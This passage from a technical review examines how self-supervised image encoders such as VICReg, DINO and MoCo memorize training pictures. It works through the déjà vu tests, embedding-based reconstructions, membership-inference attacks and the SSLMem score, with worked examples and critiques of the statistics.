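Here $T_A^{p}$ contains the $p$% of crops with the most confident guesses from the target model, and $T_B^{p}$ contains the same share for the reference model. All the crops come from pictures in A. Meehan and colleagues set $p$ to 20 because VICReg's gap was close to its largest at that value. The choice is reasonable for comparing encoders, but it also means that VICReg's score is close to the highest that any choice of $p$ would give.

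Suppose there are 1,000 crops, so each model keeps its 200 most confident guesses. If the target model gets 150 of its 200 right and the reference model gets 90 right, the score is 75% − 45%, or 30 percentage points. The target model has only 60 more right answers, which is 6% of all the crops, and the two groups of 200 may contain different pictures. The lawn mower, for example, could easily be in the target model's group but not the reference model's. The score therefore does not mean that 30% of the pictures are memorized.

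The score measures how much having the target model helps someone name hidden objects when they can choose which guesses to rely on. It rises if the guesses become more accurate or if confidence becomes a better indicator of which guesses are right.

### Results for VICReg

The reference model did far better than random guessing, so backgrounds often reveal something about objects. The target model did better still. On the 1% of crops where it was most confident, it was right nearly 95% of the time.

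Meehan and colleagues also trained classifiers with labels, using similar networks and the same random alterations, and ran the same test on them. The gap between target and reference was much smaller, even though a classifier's training connects every crop of a picture, including crops of plain background, with the picture's label. VICReg's embedding of a background crop can reveal the picture's label even though VICReg is trained without labels.

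Part of the 95% accuracy comes from crops that make the object easy to guess, rather than from memorization. The gap between the models is close to its largest at the 20% level, where it is a little over 30 percentage points, so it should be no more than about that at the 1% level. The reference model must therefore have been right on roughly 60% or more of its own most confident crops.

Meehan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use confidence to pick out vulnerable pictures. The attacker would not need a reference model, which researchers use only to measure how much of the success is due to memorization. But the attacker would need access to the encoder's embeddings, a labelled public set and the actual background crop from a training picture. Meehan and colleagues acknowledge that the exact pixels of a crop are harder to find than text for prompting a language model. They say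 they aim to reveal the effect, not to give a full account of the privacy risks.

Someone who has the background of a photograph usually has the rest of it too. An exception would be a photograph whose owner cropped a person out before publishing it, if the uncropped original was in the training data.

### How much of the training set is memorized

The déjà vu score compares groups of guesses and does not count memorized pictures. To count them, Meehan and colleagues sort the pictures into four categories based on both models' guesses for each crop.

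| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Target model right** | Correlated | Memorized |
| **Target model wrong** | Misrepresented | Unassociated |

A picture of a basketball is likely to be correlated if its crop shows a player. A picture is unassociated if neither model gets the right label from its crop. The misrepresented category should ideally be empty, since the reference model never trained on the picture and has no information specific to it, so pictures end up there by chance.

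After 1,000 epochs of VICReg training, more than 15% of the pictures fell into the memorized category. The misrepresented category stayed below 5% in every setting. Meehan and colleagues reason that chance could have put a similar number of pictures, up to 5% of the total, in the memorized category, and conclude that at least 10% of VICReg's training set is memorized.

The subtraction itself makes sense. Correlated pictures count towards both models' accuracy, so they cancel out:

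$$\text{memorized} - \text{misrepresented} = \text{target accuracy} - \text{reference accuracy}$$

The 10 points are therefore the average benefit of having trained on the pictures. Turning this average into a number of pictures takes another step. Take the two probabilities in Feldman's memorization score and apply them to naming the object from picture $i$'s crop: $p_i$ with the picture in the training set and $q_i$ without it. If chance affects the two training runs independently, the expected shares are

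$$\text{memorized} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-q_i),\qquad \text{misrepresented} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(1-p_i)$$

and the difference between them is the average of $p_i - q_i$, which is the average memorization score.

Because no picture can score more than 1, an average of 0.10 means that at least 10% of the pictures score above zero. The conclusion is right in this weak sense, but the average does not show that at least 10% are strongly memorized. The figures of 15% and 5% would fit a training set in which a tenth of the pictures score 1 and chance accounts for everything else in the two categories. They would also fit a training set in which every crop leads to the right label with a probability of 16% if the encoder trained on the picture and 6% if it did not, so that no picture scores more than 0.10. The truth probably lies between these extremes. Researchers could find out by training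 several encoders on each set and checking whether the same pictures are memorized every time.

The 10% estimate covers only whether the crop reveals the object's category. An encoder may have stored a car's colour without revealing that it is a car, or it may have stored many details of a basketball game where the crop makes the basketball obvious anyway. Neither picture would count as memorized, and for that reason 10% is too low. However, the figure comes from pictures with bounding boxes and plenty of background, and the rate could be different in the rest of the training set.

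Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that reference models often disagree about which objects can be inferred from a background, so the category of any single picture is much less certain than the overall share of pictures in each category.

### Turning embeddings into pictures

The class label "badger" doesn't specify the kind of badger or which way it faces. To find out whether encoders retain such details, Meehan and colleagues look at the crop's nearest neighbours in the public set and use an image generator, RCDM (representation-conditioned diffusion model), to produce a picture from those neighbours.

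Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, introduced RCDM to examine what an encoder's representations contain. RCDM turns random noise into a picture, using a representation to steer the result towards a picture that the encoder would represent in nearly the same way. The same representation gives different pictures when the noise changes. If all of them show a bird on water but the bird's position varies, the representation contains the bird and the water but not the position.

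Bordes and colleagues checked that the generated pictures match the representations they were made from. They encoded each generated picture and ranked 50,000 real pictures by how close their representations were to that of the generated picture. With a DINO encoder, the picture that supplied the original representation had an average rank of 1.00, so it was almost always the closest. RCDM also produced recognizable results for photographs from outside ImageNet and for blends of two representations, which it could not have done by simply returning its training pictures.

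Meehan and colleagues have only a background crop, whereas RCDM needs the backbone's representation of a whole picture. They approximate it in three steps:

1. They compute the projector's embedding of the crop.
2. They find the five public pictures with the closest embeddings.
3. They average the backbone's representations of those five pictures and give the average to RCDM.

They train a separate RCDM for each encoder, using only the public set. Neither the training photograph nor its crop ever enters the generator. What the crop contributes is the choice of five public pictures, and a choice of five out of 500,000 can carry only

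$$\log_2\binom{500{,}000}{5} \approx 88 \text{ bits}$$

of information, the equivalent of 88 yes-or-no answers. That is enough to specify a black swan facing left on dark water, but far too little for a copy of a photograph. The generated picture shows a new scene that resembles the original in some respects, and its fine details come from the public pictures and the generator.

### Swans, dams and badgers

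In the best-known example, the crop showed only water from a training photograph of a black swan, and the generated picture showed a black swan. When Meehan and colleagues repeated the procedure with water from a photograph that the encoder had not trained on, the generated picture showed a water bird, but not the kind in the photograph.

Photographs of dams show the difference between memorization and correlation. Some crops include part of a concrete structure, and both the target model and the reference model place these crops near other dams. Another crop shows only a patch of water. The reference model places it near things common in water, such as sea turtles and submarines, but the target model places it only near dams.

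Photographs of yellow garden spiders give a similar result. These spiders weave a zigzag band of silk into their webs, and the band is clearly visible in seven of the ten "most correlated" crops. Anyone who knows the pattern could name the spider. Nearly all of the ten "most memorized" crops show a blurred background with no sign of a spider.

In other examples, background crops reveal details that the labels do not include. ImageNet has one badger category for both the European and American species. Meehan and colleagues show four badger photographs with uninformative background crops, and the target model's neighbours for each crop are badgers of the same species as the one in the photograph. For aircraft carriers, crops of sky or water led to pictures of a ship from the same angle, side or front, as in the training photograph.

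These examples were selected, so they do not show how often such reconstructions succeed. For the dams and spiders, Meehan and colleagues ranked the categories by the gap in accuracy between the two models, preferring those without human faces and with at least ten strong examples each of memorization and correlation. Within each category, they chose pictures by a fixed rule. The "most memorized" pictures are those in the memorized group with the largest difference in confidence between the models. A picture can be in that group only if the reference model fails to name the object, so that failure is not additional evidence.

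The badger examples are weaker evidence, since Meehan and colleagues picked them partly by hand from the top 40. An encoder that had stored only a link between a crop and badgers in general might also find the right species from the vegetation, because American badgers live mainly in open grassland and European badgers often in woods. The reference model cannot rule this out, because its neighbours are mostly not badgers. A fairer comparison would restrict the public set to badgers and count how often each model's neighbours belong to the right species.

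## Testing released models without training a second encoder

Developers usually train the encoders they release on all the pictures they have. The released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, for example, trained on the whole ImageNet training set, so none of its pictures are left to train the reference encoder for the two-model test. The validation set contains only 50,000 pictures, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues consider too few to train a second encoder. A tester could train two new encoders on separate halves of ImageNet, but the results would apply to those encoders, not the released one.

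The test uses the reference encoder only to show what someone could guess from the background without having seen the picture. An ordinary classifier can do this too, as long as it has not trained on the tested pictures. Kokhlikyan and colleagues therefore replace the reference encoder with a classifier that predicts the hidden object directly from the background crop, and they call this the one-model test. The target model's guess still comes from a vote among the crop's nearest neighbours in the public set.

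The classifier can share training pictures with the target model, as long as the test doesn't use those pictures. It also doesn't depend on how the target model works, so researchers can train it once per dataset and use it to test many encoders.

### A ResNet50 trained on backgrounds

The first substitute is a ResNet50 trained with labels. It takes a background crop and assigns a probability to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and the most probable category is its guess. In their slides, Kokhlikyan and colleagues give the example of a crop of water from a photograph of a black swan. The guess from the target model's neighbours is "black swan" and the ResNet50's guess is "water snake", so the photograph counts as memorized.

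This kind of training has an advantage over a reference encoder because it directly rewards the network for learning which backgrounds go with which objects. A self-supervised encoder learns this only as a by-product of matching views.

A ResNet50 is also large enough to memorize its own training crops. It would then do poorly on new crops and miss real correlations, and the test would count those correlations as memorization by the target model. To limit this, Kokhlikyan and colleagues use a fairly strong weight decay of 0.1, which penalizes large parameters. They trained their reference models on one machine with eight graphics processors, but they note that with a large enough training set, training this classifier could take as much compute as training a second encoder.

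### Naive Bayes over detected objects

The second substitute takes less computation because it only requires counting. Grounded-SAM, an existing program that finds and names objects in pictures, gives each background crop a list of tags such as "water" or "pole", each with a confidence score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues keep only the tags with the highest scores (the top 1, 2, 5 or 20, depending on the experiment) because the detections can be wrong.

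A naive Bayes classifier then estimates the probability of each category $t$ from the tags $o_k$ in the crop $v$:

$$P(t\mid v) = P(t)\prod_{k\,:\,o_k\in v}\frac{P(o_k\mid t)}{P(o_k)}$$

$P(t)$ is the share of reference pictures in category $t$, $P(o_k)$ is the share of all reference crops with tag $o_k$, and $P(o_k\mid t)$ is the share of crops from category $t$ with that tag. Each fraction is how many times as common a tag is in that category as among all reference crops.

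Suppose a crop has the tags "water" and "pole", and that 10% of all reference crops have the tag "water" and 5% have "pole". With 1,000 categories of equal size, $P(t)$ is 0.001.

| Category | Crops with "water" | Crops with "pole" | Result from "water" alone | Result from both tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gondola | 80% | 40% | 0.001 × 8 = 0.008 | 0.008 × 8 = 0.064 |
| Black swan | 90% | 1% | 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 | 0.009 × 0.2 = 0.0018 |
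| Pelican | 70% | 10% | 0.001 × 7 = 0.007 | 0.007 × 2 = 0.014 |

With one tag the guess is a black swan, and with two it is a gondola. If the photograph shows a gondola and the target model's neighbours are gondolas, the picture counts as memorized when the reference uses one tag and as correlated when it uses two. The target model is the same in both cases. (The link is real: Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that sky, poles and water go with gondolas in ImageNet, as stoves and kitchens go with microwaves.)

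The method is called naive because it treats the tags as independent. If Grounded-SAM added the tag "sea" to every crop tagged "water", the formula would multiply the black swan's result by 9 twice, although the second tag adds no information. The results can exceed 1, so they are safer to use for ranking categories than as probabilities. The formula also gives a category zero if one of the tags never appeared on its reference crops, however well the other tags fit.

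### Which model trained on which pictures

Kokhlikyan and colleagues use three separate sets of ImageNet pictures: 300,000 (300 per category) to train the references, another 300,000 to test for memorization, and 500,000 more to search for nearest neighbours. They first test encoders trained on a subset of 300,000 pictures, where they can also run the two-model test for comparison. They then test the released encoders.

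| Set | Pictures | Classifier trained on it? | Subset encoder trained on it? | Released encoder trained on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 300,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tested set | 300,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public set | 500,000 | No | No | Yes |

The last cell differs from the original test, in which neither model trains on the public set. ImageNet's validation set is far too small to supply 500,000 pictures, so they must come from the training set, and the released encoders trained on all of it. A released encoder's neighbours are therefore also pictures it trained on. This could raise or lower the vote's accuracy, and it complicates any comparison between the subset encoders and the released ones.

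The test may also use fewer crops than the table suggests. Most ImageNet training pictures have no bounding boxes, so if the one-model test crops backgrounds the same way as the original test, it cannot take a crop from many of the 600,000 pictures in the reference and tested sets.

### Results for VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO

Kokhlikyan and colleagues report two déjà vu scores for each encoder, one for all tested crops and one for the most confident 20%. They plot the scores in bar charts without printed values. The scale goes up to 35 percentage points for the subset encoders and 30 for the released ones, which gives only a rough upper limit for the scores.

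Among the subset encoders, VICReg and Barlow Twins scored about the same on the ResNet50 test as on the two-model test, but DINO scored substantially lower. With naive Bayes, adding tags lowered the scores because it made the reference more accurate.

All three released encoders showed some memorization, but less than the versions trained on 300,000 images. VICReg and Barlow Twins again scored higher than DINO. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the released encoders score lower because their larger training set helps them generalize better.

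The released VICReg encoder memorized a picture of a shopping cart. The encoder's representation of the background leads to the prediction "shopping cart", but the ResNet50 and naive Bayes both predict something else. The five most strongly memorized pictures also have no clear link between background and object.

### What agreement between the tests means

The close match between the one-model and two-model scores is less impressive than it looks. For all tested crops, each score is the target model's accuracy minus the reference's accuracy. The target model is the same in both tests, so its accuracy cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

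$$\mathrm{DV}_{\text{one}} - \mathrm{DV}_{\text{two}} = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{second encoder}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{classifier}}$$

The scores match whenever the two references are correct on the same number of crops, even if the crops themselves are completely different. The match for the most confident 20% is somewhat stronger evidence, because it also depends on which guesses each reference ranks as most confident.

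The scores depend heavily on the reference's accuracy, which changes with the number of tags. Naive Bayes with two tags was about as accurate as the VICReg and Barlow Twins reference encoders, so it gives similar scores. But researchers could only know to use two tags by training those encoders, which the one-model test is meant to avoid.

Matching a second encoder may also not be the right goal. Under the déjà vu definition, the baseline is the best possible guess from the background. A more accurate reference comes closer to that guess, so the lower scores with five tags may be more accurate than those with two. Under the stability definition, the baseline is what the same kind of encoder would have revealed without training on the picture, so a classifier that outperforms such an encoder makes memorization look lower than it is.

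The comparison between subset and released encoders is less sensitive to this problem. If both are tested on the same crops with the same classifier, the classifier's accuracy cancels out, and a lower score means that the released encoder led to the right object less often. An encoder trained on more pictures should, if anything, be better at using correlations. If its score is still lower, the part of its accuracy that comes from memorization has probably fallen by at least as much as the score. This assumes that nothing else changed, but the released encoders were also trained on the public set and may differ in other training settings.

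### Disagreement about individual pictures

Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared the guesses of six references: encoders trained with VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, the ResNet50, and naive Bayes with 5 and with 20 tags. Their overall accuracies were mostly similar, and the same five categories were the easiest to guess from backgrounds for three kinds of reference (nearest neighbours, the ResNet50 and naive Bayes). But any two references agreed on only about 40% of individual pictures.

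Two references can identify the same number of objects but succeed on different pictures. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 crops, references X and Y each identify the object correctly in 210, but only 120 of these crops are the same. At least one of them succeeds on 300 crops, so their overlap is 120 out of 300, or 40%. The target model succeeds on all 300 and on another 60.

| Who names the object correctly | Pictures | Verdict with X | Verdict with Y |
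|---|---|---|---|
| Target, X and Y | 120 | Correlated | Correlated |
| Target and X | 90 | Correlated | Memorized |
| Target and Y | 90 | Memorized | Correlated |
| Target only | 60 | Memorized | Memorized |
| Nobody | 640 | Unassociated | Unassociated |

With either reference, 150 pictures count as memorized and the déjà vu score is 15 percentage points, but only 60 pictures are in both groups. Someone removing memorized pictures from a training set would therefore remove mostly different ones depending on the reference.

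The three reference encoders in the original test were trained on the same pictures, but the crops they named correctly also overlapped by only about 40%. Kokhlikyan and colleagues take this as a sign of considerable noise in any estimate of what a background reveals. A second encoder's results therefore can't be treated as the correct answers when judging the classifiers.

To reduce the noise, they looked only at pictures whose objects all three reference encoders identified correctly. None of these encoders had trained on the pictures, so the objects can probably be inferred from the backgrounds. The table below shows how many of these objects each classifier also identified, first for all such pictures and then for those with the most confident predictions.

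| Classifier | All (%) | Top 20% | Top 5% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 1 tag | 32.0 | 31.1 | 29.8 | 13.5 |
| Naive Bayes, 2 tags | 45.3 | 50.2 | 45.7 | 35.1 |
| Naive Bayes, 5 tags | 54.5 | 65.8 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Naive Bayes, 20 tags | 59.3 | 69.7 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
| ResNet50 | 58.0 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 86.5 |

The ResNet50 missed 42% of the objects that three encoders could all identify in a picture without having been trained on it. A target model could probably identify many of them too, and the one-model test would then wrongly count those pictures as memorized. Kokhlikyan and colleagues acknowledge that their references can overestimate memorization for this reason. Pictures that the ResNet50 gets right and a second encoder would get wrong can offset these errors in the total, but they don't make the result for any one picture more reliable.

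Naive Bayes with two tags comes closest to the reference encoders' accuracy, but it correctly identifies fewer than half of these objects. Its overall accuracy is close partly because it gets other pictures right.

The 86% figure for the ResNet50 is encouraging but probably comes from only 37 pictures, since all five percentages in the last column are whole multiples of 1/37 (86.5% is 32 out of 37). If so, the ResNet50 beat naive Bayes with 20 tags by just three pictures, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 72% and 94%.

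Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest using several references together, since the classifiers learn clear correlations well but do worse when a background is ambiguous. The simplest rule would count a picture as memorized only if every reference fails. In the invented example, this would reduce the count from 150 pictures to 60. The rule would miss some memorized pictures, because each added reference could also be right by luck, but it would be much easier to defend calling the remaining pictures memorized.

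### A confidence score for each picture

A yes-or-no verdict treats a narrow win in the vote like a clear one. To rank pictures, Kokhlikyan and colleagues calculate a memorization confidence for each picture $x_i$:

$$\mathrm{MemConf}(x_i) = H_{\text{classifier}}(x_i) - H_{\text{neighbours}}(x_i)$$

$H_{\text{classifier}}$ is the entropy of the classifier's probabilities for the crop, and $H_{\text{neighbours}}$ is the entropy of the labels among the target model's nearest neighbours. The score is high when the background gives the classifier little information about the label but the target model's neighbours nearly all have the same label. If the classifier's entropy is 1.60 and the neighbours' entropy is 0.66, the score is 1.60 − 0.66 = 0.94.

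For the released VICReg encoder with the ResNet50 as reference, few pictures had high scores, and these were the most likely to be memorized. Pictures with mid-range scores often belonged to easily confused categories, such as the black and gold garden spider and the European garden spider. If the ResNet50 predicts the wrong garden spider, this counts as a failure, even though the background clearly showed that the picture contained a spider. Such a picture is weak evidence that the encoder stored more than the exact species.

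The score is more useful for ranking pictures than as an absolute measure, because the two entropies it compares have different maximums. The classifier spreads its probability over 1,000 categories, so its entropy can reach $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. With 100 neighbours, as in the original test, the other entropy can reach only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. If both were at their maximum, the target model would have revealed nothing, yet the score would be 2.3, higher than in the example above.

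The formula also does not account for whether either guess is correct. Suppose the classifier is almost certain of a wrong answer, with an entropy of 0.30, while the neighbours give the right one with an entropy of 0.66. The score is −0.36, even though the picture meets the test's condition for memorization. Researchers therefore need to check the guesses first and use the score only to rank the pictures that meet the condition.

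### Which encoders the results cover

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also adapt the test to image-text models. Among encoders trained on images alone, they report results only for VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, all trained on ImageNet. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of this kind for DINOv2 or DINOv3.

The results may not carry over to these newer encoders. DINOv2's makers removed duplicates from its training set, as Scardecchia notes in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025). According to *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025), only the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models train from scratch, while the base and large versions learn by distillation, which trains them to reproduce a bigger model's outputs. A smaller version could therefore pick up information about an image from the bigger model as well as from the image itself.

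Researchers could still run the one-model test on these encoders, reusing the same classifier and tested pictures, because the encoders' training data includes ImageNet. But they would learn little about the rest of the training data, especially for DINOv3, which trains on each ImageNet picture far more often, on average, than on its other pictures. Testing those other pictures would require object labels for them, because the one-model test still depends on labels.

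## Measuring memorization without labels

Alignment measures how close together an encoder places different views of the same image and, unlike the déjà vu tests, requires no labels. Training brings these views closer together, so they may end up closer for training images than for other images.

Researchers use this difference in two ways. In membership inference, they try to infer, usually from a single encoder, whether a particular picture was in its training set. With SSLMem, a score that Wang and colleagues introduced, they measure how much training on the picture changed its alignment by comparing encoders trained with and without it. The results can disagree because an encoder can be trained on a picture without memorizing it.

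### Membership inference with EncoderMI

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, developed the first membership test for contrastive encoders, which are trained, like SimCLR's, to push different pictures apart. The test needs only the encoder's outputs. It makes 10 random views of a picture and calculates the cosine similarity of each of the 45 pairs of representations. The similarity is 1 if the two representations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest version of the test averages the similarities and counts the picture as a member of the training set if the average reaches a threshold. A more accurate version sorts the similarities and passes them to a small neural network.

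The tester needs examples of members and non-members to choose the threshold or train the network. Liu and colleagues get them by training a "shadow" encoder on 10,000 of their own pictures and holding back another 10,000. The tester uses the shadow encoder only to derive a rule, then applies that rule to the target model. Unlike a reference model, the shadow encoder never processes the picture being tested.

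Liu and colleagues trained most of their target models with MoCo, a contrastive method that compares each view with a stored queue of outputs from earlier batches. Half of the tested images came from the target model's training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the neural network was right 91.4% of the time when the shadow encoder matched the target model in kind of data, architecture and training method, and 86.2% when all three differed. The simple average reached 86.6% and 82.1%, which is most of the network's improvement over guessing.

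These target models were easy to test because each had trained on only 10,000 images for 1,600 epochs. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the training set grew.

Liu and colleagues also tested CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with captions, and reported accuracies of 66% to 75% in telling members from non-members. This result is much weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI has not released the training set and they had to use pictures from Google and Flickr as likely members. To make pictures that were certain to be non-members, they joined pairs of pictures into one. One crop of a joined picture may show a clock and another a bus, so any encoder would probably align the crops poorly, whatever it had trained on.

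### PartCrop and later tests

In *A Unified Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder via Part-aware Capability*, Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2024) object that outsiders rarely know how a company trained its encoder or which views it used. They also note that masked autoencoders learn by filling in missing patches, not by matching crops. Their own test, PartCrop, compares parts of a picture with the whole.

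PartCrop takes 128 random crops, each covering 8% to 20% of the picture, in the hope that many contain a part of an object, such as a dog's muzzle. It also gets a separate representation for each location in the whole picture. It then compares a crop with every location and turns the similarities into probabilities $v_j$ that add up to 1. If the crop matches only a few locations, the probabilities are concentrated there. PartCrop measures this by how far they are from a uniform distribution $u$:

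$$D = \sum_j u_j \log\frac{u_j}{v_j}$$

The method makes a similar comparison with a randomly generated distribution, which gives two numbers per crop. A small neural network uses all 256 numbers to predict whether the picture was in the training set. The method relies on Zhu and colleagues' observation that encoders tend to match parts more sharply in their training pictures than in others.

Zhu, Zha and colleagues (2025) compared the two tests in an extended version, *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder*, using encoders trained on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 tiny training images in 100 classes. The tester already knew half of the members and half of the non-members and had to classify the rest.

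| Target model | EncoderMI accuracy (%) | PartCrop accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 57.3 | 77.2 |
| DINO | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| MAE | 51.7 | 58.4 |
| VICReg | 50.6 | 55.3 |

PartCrop did not always score highest. For DINO encoders trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, it scored 56.1%, while EncoderMI scored 63.9%.

An attack with accuracy near 50% can still be useful. For VICReg, PartCrop found only 14% of the members, but 80.6% of the pictures it labelled as members were labelled correctly. It therefore wrongly flagged only about 3.4% of the non-members. Someone who wants to show that a company used a particular photograph may care more about this low false-alarm rate than about overall accuracy.

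Membership tests are less accurate when the encoder's training set is larger. PartCrop's accuracy for MoCo was 66.0% when the encoder had trained on ImageNet's usual 1.3 million images, but 51.4% when it had trained on about 13 million.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, tested EncoderMI on three versions of MoCo, each trained on 20,000 CIFAR-100 pictures. With a ResNet-18 backbone, its accuracy was 50.0% on the first version, 59.2% on the second and 74.7% on the third. Liu and colleagues reported 91.4% on the first version with the same backbone. They used a CIFAR-10 training set half the size, but that hardly seems enough to explain a fall to chance, so other details of the training or the test probably matter too.

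Sun and colleagues also propose a test based on the length of an image's representation, which does not require comparing views. They report that it matches or beats existing tests with fewer queries. For the older tests, they list the share of training images found at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. These values follow almost exactly from each test's overall precision, so they don't show whether a test's most confident answers are more reliable than the rest.

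*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) appears to be the most recent test of membership inference on self-supervised encoders, though it covers heart recordings rather than images. For masked autoencoders, the test uses the error in filling in hidden parts of a recording. If an encoder has trained on nearly everyone in a dataset, the people it has not trained on come from other datasets, so a test might succeed just by distinguishing between datasets.

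*OpenLVLM-MIA* (2025), a benchmark for models that process pictures and text, checks for this problem by training a simple classifier to separate members from non-members using their DINOv2 representations, without any output from the model under test. If the classifier succeeds, the two groups differ in content, and a membership test could exploit that difference. The joined pictures in the CLIP experiment would very likely fail this check.

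### Why an unused picture can look like a training picture

Even when members and non-members come from the same source, some images are easier to align than others. Any two crops of a clear blue sky look much the same, so almost any encoder gives them similar representations, whereas crops of a crowded market stall might show different things, such as a pineapple, a hand and a price tag.

The similarities in this example are invented. The threshold is 0.80, and the last column is the similarity in the target model minus the similarity in an encoder trained without the picture.

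| Picture | Did the target model train on it? | Similarity in target model | Similarity in encoder trained without it | Verdict of membership test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | No | 0.93 | 0.93 | Member | 0.00 |
| Calm lake | Yes | 0.90 | 0.88 | Member | 0.02 |
| Market stall | Yes | 0.74 | 0.55 | Non-member | 0.19 |
| Toolbox | No | 0.56 | 0.55 | Non-member | 0.01 |

The test misclassifies the sky image because that image is easy to align. The test's correct result for the lake has little to do with training, because the other encoder aligns the lake almost as well. Training has the largest effect on the market stall, but the test misses it because its similarity is below the threshold.

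The same problem can affect whole datasets. Zhu and colleagues trained EncoderMI on one dataset and applied it to encoders trained on another. In several cases it classified every picture as a member of the training set, probably because the rule it had learned did not work on the new pictures.

Wang and colleagues extend their triangle-inequality argument about overlapping views to pictures that an encoder never trained on. Suppose every view of a new sky photograph looks the same as a view of some training picture, and the views of those training pictures also overlap. Then a chain of views from, say, $b$ training pictures connects any two views of the new photograph. If passing through each training picture changes the representation by at most $c$, the representations of the two views are at most $bc$ apart.

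### The SSLMem formula

SSLMem deals with easy pictures by including the second encoder in the definition. Let $S$ be a training set that contains picture $x$, let $S\setminus x$ be the same set without it, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training procedure. Encoders $f$ come from training on $S$, and encoders $g$ from training on $S\setminus x$. The score is

$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathcal{A}(S\setminus x)}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g,x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(S)}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f,x)\right]$$

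The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is smaller when a picture's views are closer together, so the score is positive if training on the picture brought them closer. A picture of a clear sky scores near zero because its loss is small whether or not the encoder trained on it. The score is Feldman's leave-one-out comparison, with alignment in place of the correct label.

Wang and colleagues found high memorization scores across a wide range of alignment losses in $f$, as with the market stall in the example. The pictures with the lowest loss did not have the highest scores.

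### Four sets of pictures

An exact calculation would require many encoders trained with and without each picture. Wang and colleagues approximate it by training $f$ and $g$ on mostly the same pictures. For CIFAR-10, both encoders train on 40,000 shared pictures. Encoder $f$ also trains on 5,000 candidate pictures, while $g$ trains on 5,000 independent pictures instead. Neither encoder trains on the 5,000 extra pictures, which come from CIFAR-10's test set.

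The mean scores below are for masked autoencoders with a small vision transformer as the backbone. Each mean covers 5,000 pictures.

| Set | Did $f$ train on it? | Did $g$ train on it? | Mean SSLMem score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Yes | No | 0.307 |
| Shared | Yes | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra | No | No | 0.100 |
| Independent | No | Yes | −0.312 |

The candidate and independent sets are the main check on the method. Each encoder aligns the pictures that only it trained on more closely than the other encoder does, and the gap is about the same size for both sets. The shared pictures score near zero because both encoders trained on them, but both may still have memorized them equally.

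The independent set is needed because removing the candidates without replacing them would leave $g$ with 10% less training data. Wang and colleagues tried this and found that $g$ had worse alignment in general, which would have raised every score. They decided against training the encoders on completely separate halves of the data because differences between them would then be harder to attribute to particular pictures.

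Wang and colleagues varied the overlap for SimCLR encoders to see how much it matters. The mean candidate score was 0.325 when 70% of the data was shared, 0.339 at 80% and 0.337 at 85%. They conclude that an 80% overlap is enough and that smaller overlaps make the measure less precise. The evidence is limited, because the drop at 70% is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs, about 0.01.

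A large overlap also hides some memorization of near-duplicates. If a candidate has one near-duplicate elsewhere in CIFAR-10's training set, that duplicate has about an 80% chance of being in the shared set and about a 10% chance of being in the independent set. In both cases $g$ trains on it, which probably lowers the candidate's score.

### Normalization and seeds

Wang and colleagues normalize twice. They scale every representation to length 1, so an encoder cannot get a higher score just by producing larger numbers. They then calculate the difference in alignment loss for each picture and divide it by the range of these differences, which is the largest minus the smallest:

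$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(g,x)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(f,x)}{\text{largest difference}-\text{smallest difference}}$$

Dividing each difference by the range keeps the scores between −1 and 1, but it also makes every score depend on the most extreme pictures. If a picture has a difference of 0.06 and the range is 0.20, its score is 0.30. If one unusual picture stretches the range to 0.40, the score falls to 0.15, even though the first picture's difference is still 0.06. A mean score of 0.307 therefore does not show that the encoder memorized 31% of the pictures, and small differences between the scores of two encoders may come from their most extreme pictures.

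Wang and colleagues repeat each experiment with three random seeds. For the masked autoencoders on CIFAR-10, the mean candidate score had a standard deviation of 0.013 across seeds. This average is therefore fairly stable, but three seeds are few for estimating a single image's expected values in the definition.

Scores also vary a great deal from picture to picture. Wang and colleagues report "effect sizes" of 101 for the candidate mean and 53 for the extra mean, each compared with zero. These values are implausibly large for ordinary effect sizes but plausible for t statistics, which grow with the number of pictures. If they are t statistics, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.21 in the candidate set and 0.13 in the extra set. Assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions, a random candidate would then score higher than a random extra picture only about 80% of the time,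 so a single picture's score is much less conclusive than the clear difference between the two groups.

### Pictures that neither encoder trained on

Scores on the extra pictures should average zero, because the encoders have training sets of the same size from the same source and neither should be better at aligning new pictures. Wang and colleagues describe these scores as "around 0" in their main text, but in their appendix they test the mean of 0.100 and find it significantly above zero. They note that neither encoder trained on the extra pictures, whereas both trained on the shared ones. This explains why the two sets might differ, but not why $f$ would do better than $g$ on pictures that are new to both.

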